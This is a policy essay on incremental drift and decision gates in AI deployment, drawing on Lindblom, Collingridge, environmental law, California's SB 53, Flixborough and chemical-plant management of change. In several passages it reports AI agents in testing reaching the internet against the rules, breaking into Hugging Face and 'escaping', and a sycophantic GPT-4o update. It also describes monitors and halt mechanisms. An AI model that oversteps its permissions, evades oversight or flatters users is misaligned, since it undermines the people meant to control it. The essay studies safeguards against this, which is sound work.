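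Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive analysis had held up well. Lindblom's faith in mutual adjustment is harder to share. The churches can organise something for Sunday mornings, but a family whose home stood in the path of the highway can't get it back. Lindblom accepted that a decade might pass before anyone acted on behalf of a neglected interest, and by then people may have come to depend on the road.

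### Etzioni's two cameras

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected in his 1967 reply, "Mixed-Scanning", that bargaining favours whoever is already powerful, and that people who consider only small changes overlook large ones. He quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding's complaint that, on this view, we stagger through history "like a drunk putting one disjointed incremental foot after another".

Etzioni also thought that many small decisions depend on a large one. American defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national output when the Korean War began, and stayed near the new level for the rest of the 1950s. The yearly budgets after that made small adjustments to a level that the decision to fight had set. He wrote that without a fundamental decision of this kind, small decisions amount to drifting.

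Etzioni's remedy was to combine the two methods, like a weather satellite that uses one camera to cover the whole sky in little detail and another to zoom in on whatever looks unusual. An organisation would occasionally review its general direction, rule out options with a crippling objection, and examine only the remaining ones closely. In *The Active Society* (1968), he advised organisations to carry out a decision in stages, leave the most expensive and least reversible stages until last, and repeat the broad review at set intervals even if all seemed well.

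It can be hard to tell in advance which decisions are fundamental. OpenAI's executives thought they were approving a demonstration when they launched ChatGPT. Etzioni's scheduled reviews partly address this problem, because executives reviewing the launch two months later would have seen a mass audience and a good reason to reconsider what the company was running.

### Collingridge's conditions

David Collingridge, who described how people tend to understand a technology only after it has become expensive to change, wanted them to make decisions they could correct. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can't prove a theory true and should look for evidence against it. Collingridge thought decision-makers should likewise look for evidence that their choices were wrong. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake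 does little damage in the meantime, and if they can undo the decision at little expense.

Applied to a small step, this gives four conditions.

1. Someone looks for evidence of a mistake, and that evidence can arrive before the next step.
2. A mistake would do limited damage before anyone noticed it.
3. Going back is cheap, and will still be cheap once people have got used to the change.
4. A person with authority can stop the step or reverse it.

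The fourth is implicit in Collingridge's account, since a cheap correction is no use if nobody can order it.

In a later book, *The Management of Scale* (1992), David Collingridge identified features that make a technology hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on its own infrastructure. Suppose an electricity company can build one large power station for $1 billion or ten small ones, one after another, for $120 million each. If demand turns out to be half the forecast, the company can stop after five small stations, which cost $400 million less than the large one. If the forecast is right, it needs all ten, which cost $200 million more. If these are the only two possible outcomes, building small stations has the lower expected cost when the chance of low demand is above one in three.

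A company that stays flexible may therefore lose customers to a rival that gambles on the large station and gets lucky. Collingridge's advice is also of limited use if a single mistake could be disastrous, because the mistake may leave nobody able to correct it.

### OpenAI's argument for learning from use

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, or releasing systems in steps, resembles Lindblom's. In March 2022 the company published lessons from running GPT-3. Its staff had worried about disinformation, but the misuse they detected included spam promoting dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI might not have foreseen these misuses by thinking harder before launch.

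In "Planning for AGI and beyond", from February 2023, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. The company recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

OpenAI restated the case in March 2025 in "How we think about safety and alignment". It said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single moment, and that this view had made it cautious with GPT-2. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

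Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that OpenAI had misdescribed it. The company had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He considered this entirely consistent with iterative deployment and said caution had been part of that method from the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, makes a more basic objection. In 2022 he argued that people must get the first dangerously capable system right on the first critical try, because a serious failure would leave no chance to learn from it. He and OpenAI disagree mainly about how much the behaviour of one model reveals about the next. A weaker model's faults are useful warnings if abilities grow smoothly, but if a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't attempt, their good behaviour is weak evidence about how it will use that ability.

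The sycophantic GPT-4o update supports part of OpenAI's argument, because real use revealed a problem the tests had missed and the company could restore the old model. But the update had reached everyone before OpenAI recognised the problem. A slower rollout could have revealed it while exposing fewer people.

Public use also can't reveal dangers that appear before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI later restricted training, a stage its original argument had largely left out.

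### Resilience before sweeping commitments

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to governments in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and expect people to remain in control of it. They think that experts will keep disagreeing about catastrophic risk and that estimates of its probability have no sound basis, because no comparable past events exist to count. They therefore argue that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

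They call this approach resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from accidents, attacks and surprises, whatever their source. Their examples include early-warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as licences to build powerful models or a ban on open weights. They think it would be impractical because the knowledge is already widespread, and brittle because a leak or a flaw in one widely used model could defeat it. Holden Karnofsky's belief that a rigid promise to pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement lends some support to their suspicion of sweeping commitments.

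Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to cautiously promote competition, including through open models, and to be ready to change course. Promoting open models conflicts with being ready to change course, because nobody can recall published weights. They also argue, too optimistically, that organisations will make a system prove itself in minor tasks before trusting it with consequential ones. Yet by mid-2026 people were running many Claude Code sessions with almost every check switched off, and some of the agents in OpenAI's research environment had reached the internet against the rules.

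*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he concludes that AI is not normal. He thinks dangers can emerge that even its developers don't expect, which may justify the government in keeping some products off the market.

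Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restricting access to AI gains a few months at most, because open models are so close behind the best closed ones, and that gaining more time would require ever stricter controls. They point to American restrictions on encryption software, which the government rolled back after years of dispute, and to automated tools for finding software flaws, which became a mainstay of defence even though attackers could download them too.

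Stephen Downes, an education writer who disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, describes the choice as one big intervention against many little ones. But somebody has to make all the little ones. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and power companies all to act, and that governments have done too little. *Radical Optionality* stresses that building the capacity to govern very powerful AI takes years, so governments can't wait until such AI exists. The case for resilience is therefore strongest as a reason to start now. If governments delay, they may face a sudden danger with only the drastic measures that Kapoor and Narayanan wanted to avoid.

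### One practice that passes and one that fails

Anthropic's introduction of auto mode in Claude Code comes close to meeting Collingridge's conditions. The company offered it as an option for months and tested it before making it the default. A user can interrupt the agent or return to manual approval at any time, and Anthropic can change the default back.

The setting is easier to reverse than what an agent does under it, though. Switching back to manual mode won't restore a deleted database, so a company also needs backups and limits on what the agent can reach. The October extension to other Claude apps met the first condition less well, and going back gets harder for customers, such as Nuro, that come to rely on overnight agents.

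Building data centres fails most of the conditions, even when a company orders them one at a time. Suppose it orders one every six months, and each takes two years to build and another year to show whether it is profitable. By the time the first results arrive, after three years, the company has ordered six. If each costs $10 billion, it has committed $60 billion based on its original guess about demand.

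The company does get some evidence sooner, because it can see whether its existing data centres are full, but it can't tell from current demand what customers will want when the sixth building opens. The chief executive can refuse to order a seventh, but she can't cheaply cancel those already ordered. To make cancelling easier, she could pay more for shorter leases or a right to cancel, much as the electricity company could pay extra for small power stations.

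A company that approves one building at a time keeps each commitment small. But if it orders buildings faster than results come in, the sixth approval may have little more evidence behind it than the first.

Small steps lead to learning when a bad result can still change the next step. Getting the result quickly isn't enough. NASA's engineers often found O-ring damage in time to stop the next launch, but they came to accept each new kind of damage. A bad result is more likely to change the next step if the people in charge have said beforehand which result would make them turn back.

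## Records and fixed baselines that make drift visible

People can agree in advance to turn back at a certain point, but someone still has to notice when they reach it. With drift this is difficult, because each step looks small and often nobody keeps the steps in one place. An observer needs four things:

- *A baseline that doesn't move*, such as the state of a practice on a fixed date.
- *A running total* of how far the practice has moved since then.
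- *A record of each change*, with its date, its reason and the person who approved it.
- *A reader*, whose job includes looking at the total.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly wrote in 1995 that, without a fixed baseline, each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. Stocks could therefore collapse over a century without any generation recording the whole loss. Similarly, an engineer who joins an AI company this year may take for granted whatever its agents already do without asking permission.

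### Projects cut into pieces

Environmental law has dealt with this problem for about fifty years. Many countries make developers assess the effects of a large project before starting it. This rule needs a threshold for "large", which gives developers a reason to stay just below it or split one big project into several small ones.

Ireland set its thresholds for environmental assessment by area. It exempted peat cutting on less than 50 hectares and new forests of less than 200 hectares, a figure it later lowered to 70. Neighbouring landowners could each plant just under the limit and cover a whole valley without an assessment. The European Commission took Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against it in September 1999 (case C-392/96). Ireland did not dispute that peat-cutting projects had never been assessed, or that farmers had cleared much land without assessment in the Burren,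 a rare limestone landscape. The court held that a government can't set thresholds by size alone and ignore projects' locations and combined effects, or let developers avoid the law by splitting projects.

The United States had similar rules from 1978. Federal agencies had to consider a project's effects when added to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future projects, whoever carried them out. The rules covered harm from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency also couldn't treat an effect as insignificant by calling the action temporary or breaking it into small parts. Under a similar rule, a company could not have skipped a safety review by calling a launch a "research preview".

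The federal government narrowed all this in 2025. In February the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that had written the rules, moved to withdraw them, and they lapsed in April. In May the Supreme Court held that the agency reviewing a proposed 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah didn't have to assess the extra drilling and refining the line might lead to, because those were separate projects. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far a review should reach.

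### How well cumulative review has worked

Developers and agencies have a poor record of assessing cumulative effects when each writes its own assessment. Lance McCold and James Holman examined 89 short environmental assessments by American agencies from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig concluded in 2006 that Canada's practice of cumulative effects assessment at the time might be doing more harm than good. An applicant has little information about its neighbours' plans and no reason to look hard for cumulative effects that might get its application rejected.

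Enforcement can also come too late. In 2014 an American appeals court found that the federal energy regulator had wrongly reviewed one gas pipeline upgrade separately from three closely connected ones, but the company had already put the upgrade into service in November 2013.

For decades, British Columbia approved oil wells, roads and logging one at a time on land where the Blueberry River First Nations held treaty rights to hunt, fish and trap. By 2018, 85 per cent of the area lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. In 2021 a judge ruled that the combined effect had broken the treaty, although no single permit had. In 2023 the province and the First Nations agreed to cap new disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year. The court could act because somebody had measured the disturbance across the whole area and compared it with what the treaty promised in 1900.

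Cumulative review also has drawbacks. The Utah railway's assessment was about 3,600 pages long even without covering the drilling and refining, and the Supreme Court thought such reviews had delayed much useful building. A short list of numbers that somebody keeps up to date, with a limit for each, would probably do more good than another chapter in every application.

### California's duty to publish and explain changes

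California's disclosure law for companies that build frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires these companies to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it redacts anything, it must explain why as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

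SB 53 creates a dated record of changes with reasons, which is more than most companies offered before. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification", so in practice the company is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. Anthropic called its 2025 change to the rules on insiders "minor", and under SB 53 it might have concluded that it didn't have to give a justification. The law also requires a reason for each modification but no comparison with the first version, so a company could honestly justify ten changes in a row without anyone having to defend their combined effect.

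California's SB 53 is weakest on who checks the records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, presenting the law as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards, and public bodies verify what they say. The paper accepts that California still has to build much of the capacity to verify these disclosures.

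Outsiders have already used the published promises to challenge a developer. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments for its latest releases, including for loss of control, despite committing to do so. This is an allegation, but nobody could have made it without a written commitment to check the releases against.

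Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regards this as a mistake. SB 53 treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November the state sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and alleges that the company assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped.

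### What is in force in December 2026

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that don't yet apply. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The act lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could define terms that California left vague. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the Illinois law, signed in July, as the first to require outside audits of large developers.

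| | When it applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The new office, and the attorney general, who can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits only from 1 January 2028 | An independent auditor, every year |

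The Illinois audits matter most for detecting drift, because they make someone outside the company responsible for regularly reading the record. But the audits check compliance, so an auditor can give a clean report to a company that followed its framework, even if the framework is much weaker than it was three years earlier.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override these laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against "onerous and excessive" state AI rules, as KPMG describes, but an order can't repeal a state law. A House draft in June 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws and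 let Washington block unsafe models. Congress has passed neither. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) found that none of the three main bills on frontier AI would displace stronger state laws. So California's law stands, and it is the only one of the three state laws that companies have to obey this month.

### Version histories and outside scores

Some companies published changes to their policies before any law required it. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic's page on its Responsible Scaling Policy listed eight dated versions. For four of them it also provided a *redline*, a copy that marks every alteration. Each redline compares a version with the previous one, the same kind of comparison that let O-ring damage come to seem normal. Readers who want to know how version 3.3 differs from the 2023 original have to compare the two themselves. Anthropic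 could easily fix this by adding a second redline against version 1.0, though after a complete rewrite a table of old and new promises would be easier to follow.

Outsiders can do this work instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 51, so most companies could improve a good deal without inventing anything.

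The criteria stay the same from year to year, so the scores work as a fixed baseline. Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study, and both scored lower afterward.

| | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: when AI is speeding up AI research too much | Compared with the pace of 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews safety | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
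| xAI: outside testers | Would test the company's safeguards | May receive unredacted documents |
| xAI: warning the police | Would notify them immediately | "May notify" them |

In the first row, the baseline is no longer fixed. If the pace of AI research doubled by 2027, that would clearly cross the earlier threshold. Under the later wording, someone could compare 2027 with 2026, which would also count as history by then, and find only a modest increase. Anthropic's policy still defines its equivalent threshold relative to progress from 2018 to 2024.

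The first draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking results exceeded the draft's threshold. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. Someone who read only the final text would not have known that xAI had ever proposed one.

Stelling and colleagues caution that these comparisons have limits, because a company may tighten its practice while simplifying its text, or write good promises and break them. They praise Anthropic for explaining at length why it dropped its promise to pause, since most of the other changes came with no clear reason. Their scores also involve judgement. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and the study gives two different governance scores for that company, 38 and 42 per cent. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but anyone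 can check the changes in wording.

### A register for agent autonomy

Published frameworks seldom cover everyday questions, such as how much an agent may do before someone checks its work. A company could track these itself, using American air pollution law as a model. Since 1977, that law has set a baseline for pollution in each clean area and capped the total increase above it. In an ordinary area, the annual average for sulphur dioxide may rise by at most 20 micrograms per cubic metre. If five factories have each added 4, a sixth can't get a permit until someone cuts emissions, even if it would add less than any of the others.

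Suppose a software company starts a register on 1 January with four indicators:

1. the share of agents' actions that no person approves;
2. the length of a long run, which only one run in a hundred exceeds;
3. the number of company systems that agents can change;
4. the share of actions that nobody could undo within an hour.

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code show that a developer can already measure things like the first two. The company allows any change that raises an indicator by up to 20 per cent over its current level, but sets a cumulative limit of 50 per cent above the January figure. Over six months, teams propose six changes.

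| | No approval | Long run | Systems | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 40% | 30 min | 10 | 4.0% |
| February: agents run tests without asking | 46% | 30 min | 10 | 4.0% |
| March: longer time limit | 46% | 35 min | 10 | 4.0% |
| April: access to a customer database | 46% | 35 min | 11 | 4.4% |
| May: agents install software without asking | 53% | 35 min | 11 | 4.4% |
| June: agents send routine emails overnight | 53% | 41 min | 12 | 4.8% |
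| July: agents edit server settings without asking | 61% | 41 min | 12 | 4.8% |
| *Cumulative limit* | *60%* | *45 min* | *15* | *6.0%* |

The largest single increase is 17 per cent, so all six changes pass the step-by-step check. The cumulative check stops the July change, because 61 per cent is more than one and a half times 40. The head of engineering then has to review all six changes together, alongside the January figures. She can approve the total, reverse some of the changes or narrow the last one, and she records her reasons.

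Changes in separate indicators can also combine, as the changes to GPT-4o did. The riskiest actions are those that nobody approves and that are hard to undo. If the two features are independent, such actions made up 1.6 per cent of the total in January (0.40 × 0.04) and 2.5 per cent in June (0.53 × 0.048). This is a 59 per cent increase, so a limit on the combined figure would have prompted a review a month earlier, when every separate indicator was still within bounds.

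To remain useful, the register has to record what agents actually do each month as well as the changes that managers approve, because engineers who write their own allow-rules can raise the first indicator without proposing anything. It also has to keep the January column. If the company approved 61 per cent and then treated that as the new baseline, the next review would not come until 91.5 per cent. The head of engineering may have good reasons to set a higher limit, but whoever reviews the next change should still see that the figure began at 40 per cent.

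The 50 per cent limit is arbitrary. Its main advantage is that the company picks it before anyone is waiting for a particular change, when a stricter number would not hold anyone up. Setting it too low would send the head of engineering so many reviews that she might start approving them as automatically as developers approve permission prompts.

### Ways a good record can fail

Many important details are never made public. OpenAI's trouble in July came from network rules and gaps in monitoring, which a framework under SB 53 doesn't have to list. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But these summaries aren't public, so rivals, journalists and researchers can't compare one with the next.

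People can also improve a number without changing what it is meant to measure. In July the agents in the example take 610 of every 1,000 actions without approval. If the company counted 100 extra harmless actions, such as opening a file, and added an approval prompt for each, the share would fall to 610 out of 1,100, or 55 per cent. The register would show a safe figure, but engineers would have more prompts to click through and agents could still edit the servers. A reader from outside the team who can look at samples of the actions is more likely to catch this than a manager who sees only the percentage.

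An accurate record doesn't make anyone act, even if someone reads it. NASA's engineers documented the damage to the O-rings flight by flight. More than 25 years after the ruling against Ireland, Ireland's environment agency reported 38 large peat-cutting operations without the permission they needed. A developer in California can remove a safeguard from its framework and still comply with SB 53 if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, whether or not any official finds those reasons convincing.

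## Rules that force an open decision

Chemical plants have had to deal with drift for longer than AI companies have. A hurried repair to a plant can undo its designers' work. The main protection is *management of change*, a procedure under which someone must review and authorise any change to the plant before it is made. It is an example of a *decision gate*, a point that work may not pass until a named person or body approves it.

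### The pipe at Flixborough

Nypro's plant at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through six large reactors in a row. On 27 March 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth. As Mundy explains in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, managers met the next day and decided to remove the reactor and run a pipe from the fourth to the sixth. They didn't yet know what had caused the crack. Staff had earlier sprayed a small leak with cooling water, without anyone treating this as a change that needed review, and nitrates in the water had weakened the steel.

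Each reactor stood slightly lower than the one before, so the pipe needed a dog-leg. Robert Skelton of Cambridge University, quoted in Chemistry World, says its layout was sketched in chalk on the workshop floor. Nypro's engineers calculated that the pipe was wide enough for the flow and that a straight pipe of that kind would withstand the pressure. The pressure pushed on each end with a force of more than 30 tonnes. These forces would have cancelled out in a straight pipe, but the dog-leg offset them, so they twisted the pipe and strained the flexible joints that held it. Only a few scaffold poles supported the pipe's weight.

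The pipe held for two months, then gave way on 1 June while staff were restarting the plant, and the escaping vapour exploded. Jenson, Lawford and colleagues report in *Safety under scrutiny* that the blast killed 28 workers and injured 36. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room.

Nypro's managers partly decided that the plant would rely on the bypass pipe. They had the authority to bypass the reactor and chose to do so at an identifiable meeting, but they were choosing how to resume production and hadn't studied the risks or the other options. Nypro had not replaced the works engineer, who had left earlier that year, so the site had no senior mechanical engineer to ask whether the pipe was safe.

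### The American rule, step by step

OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from the US federal workplace safety regulator, made management of change compulsory. A US energy department handbook, DOE (2004), reproduces the relevant part, 29 CFR 1910.119(l).

1. *Staff ask whether it is a change.* The rule covers alterations to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to any facility that affects a hazardous process. It exempts only a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old valve's design specification.
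2. *Before making the change, the employer addresses five points:* its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it.
3. *The employer informs and trains* everyone whose work the change affects before the process starts up again.
4. *The employer updates the plant's records*, so that the next reviewer starts from an accurate description.

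The rule doesn't specify who signs, so each employer sets its own authorisation requirements. Mundy recommends matching the approver's seniority to the risk that remains and using software that lets only qualified people sign.

OSHA separately requires written upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, along with the consequences of going outside them. A reviewer can therefore compare a change with the plant's design instead of with last month's practice. At Flixborough, a 20-inch pipe in place of a reactor could not have passed as a replacement in kind, and a reviewer who asked for its technical basis would have found that nobody had properly designed it.

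### How plants get round it

The question about time matters because people are less careful with things they call temporary. *Manage Temporary Changes*, a 2012 bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a plant whose staff were in a hurry to fit a pressure sensor. They used light tubing, considered it temporary and skipped the review. About three years later the tubing burst, and the resulting fire destroyed the plant. Washington State's refinery rule now explicitly covers temporary pipe repairs.

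At BP's refinery in Texas City, staff used a management of change review to decide where to put an office trailer, but contractors moved in before anyone had resolved the safety questions the review had raised. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 people in and around the trailers.

OSHA began a special programme of refinery inspections in 2007, and management of change was among the parts of the rule it cited most often. Citations don't show how many changes refineries handled properly, and nobody can count the explosions the rule has prevented. In the accidents, people either failed to recognise that they were making a change, or recognised it and went ahead before the review was complete.

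### Four gates for AI

An AI company that adopted the rule would soon have to decide what counts as a replacement in kind. A new model may fit the same software and take the same instructions as the old one yet behave differently, so the company should treat it as a change even when customers don't have to alter anything.

Developers already use some gates of this type, and could use others.

| Gate | What triggers it | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
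|---|---|---|---|
| Review between stages, as at OpenAI | A model is about to move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | Company leaders, often with advice from a safety group | The model stays where it is |
| Capability threshold | Tests show a dangerous ability, or can't rule it out | At OpenAI, its leaders; at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Work continues until someone finds that the model has crossed the line |
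| Expiry date | The calendar | Whoever would have to renew the practice | The practice ends |
| Authority to halt | A serious alert | The person on duty | Work continues, unless the rule is to pause after a set time |

In November 2026, OpenAI described the stages it takes a model through, from research to public release. In research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Employees then start to use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before employees can use it this way, the model must pass tests of its behaviour and of how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Public release requires more tests, including outside ones for the most capable models.

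In September, OpenAI wrote that a developer should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said these would ideally be full safety cases, but called that standard "aspirational". A safety case can expose drift because developers have to state their assumptions in it. If the case depends on a model having no internet access, a team that wants to grant access has to reopen the case.

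### Safety cases that assume the answer

The quality of a safety case depends on how willing its writers are to doubt that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this instead of looking for hazards.

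Outsiders would struggle to spot this at an AI company. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI evaluation centre, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that nobody outside a company can confirm that the model it tested is the one it runs, or that its published transcripts are complete. Tang suggests borrowing from software, where a *hash* (a short code computed from a file) can show whether two copies are identical.

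A company can also lose its reviewers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, a company could keep every gate in its policy while reassigning the people who know how to operate them. Partly because of Nypro's missing engineer, Mundy thinks firms should review changes in personnel as well as equipment.

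Reviewers may also run out of time before a launch. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes a minimum wait. A developer would file a new model's hash with an auditor, and could then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. The wait would guarantee testers some time before a launch, though a company could spend all of it on weak tests.

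### Thresholds that measure the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with a "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject.

Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026, so these thresholds do sometimes take effect. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the framework it wrote to comply with new laws, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it was. This default is sensible because otherwise a company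 could avoid triggering a threshold by running inconclusive tests.

Much of the drift in this field is in what people let models do, which capability thresholds don't measure. When Claude Code's users switched off permission prompts, the change would not have crossed any threshold, because the model had not become more capable.

### Permissions that expire

An expiry date ends a practice unless someone renews it. In a chemical plant, managers can set a due date for every temporary repair and track how many are overdue. An AI company could do the same with permissions. Suppose a team wants its agents to edit server settings without asking. The manager allows it for 90 days, and on day 91 the agents have to ask again unless she has renewed the permission. To renew it, she has to look at what the agents changed in those 90 days and what went wrong.

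An expiry date requires the people who want to continue a practice to raise the question themselves. Normally, someone who is worried about the practice has to get it onto an agenda, and may decide, like the school administrators in Springdale, that there is no point.

An expiry date can become a formality too. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. Texas has had more success with state agencies, which it abolishes unless the legislature votes to keep them. The state has kept most of them but closed or merged dozens since 1977. One difference is that a commission studies each Texas agency and publishes its findings before the vote, while a president can renew an emergency by signing a short notice.

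The first expiry date should come before people depend on the practice. If OpenAI had given ChatGPT's "research preview" a four-week limit, executives would have had to discuss what the product had become at the end of December 2022. A one-year limit would not have been credible, because too many people would have depended on ChatGPT by then for OpenAI to withdraw it. Companies should also put expiry dates only on permissions, because a safeguard with an expiry date could lapse if nobody remembered to renew it.

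### A person who can stop the work

OpenAI's 35-second halt for research models runs on a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that a model's output also stops if that system breaks down. This is a good default because an agent can't escape the control by disabling the system.

Deciding to halt a run usually takes longer than halting it, so even a switch that works in 35 seconds can't make up for a slow decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a model reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. Either staff didn't class the alert as serious, or they ran about two hours past OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for ruling out a false alarm.

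OpenAI told two members of Congress on 2 September that it was building automated shutdown, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI now uses an automatic stop when a model reaches the internet, which suits a rule whose violations are clear. When a violation is less clear, a company still needs someone who can stop an expensive run without first persuading the people who want its results.

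### Updates under the EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but those duties apply either way.

A company that signs has to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including why it considers the risks acceptable. OpenAI promises in its framework to record the conditions under which that justification might no longer hold, so a later reader can check whether those conditions have arisen. A company must update the report if it has reason to think the justification has been "materially undermined", for example by further training, new uses or a serious incident. If the company deliberately changed the model, it has to finish the new assessment before offering the altered version in the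 EU.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable comparison. The first exception is fairly well designed because it measures change since the last update, so small changes add up even if the company skips several updates in a row. But each new report resets the baseline, and the company is the first to judge what is "material".

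The Code has separate rules for changes to the company's framework. Signatories review the framework at least once a year, keep a log of what changed and why, and send the AI Office new versions within five business days. OpenAI takes material changes to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes its reasons within 30 days.

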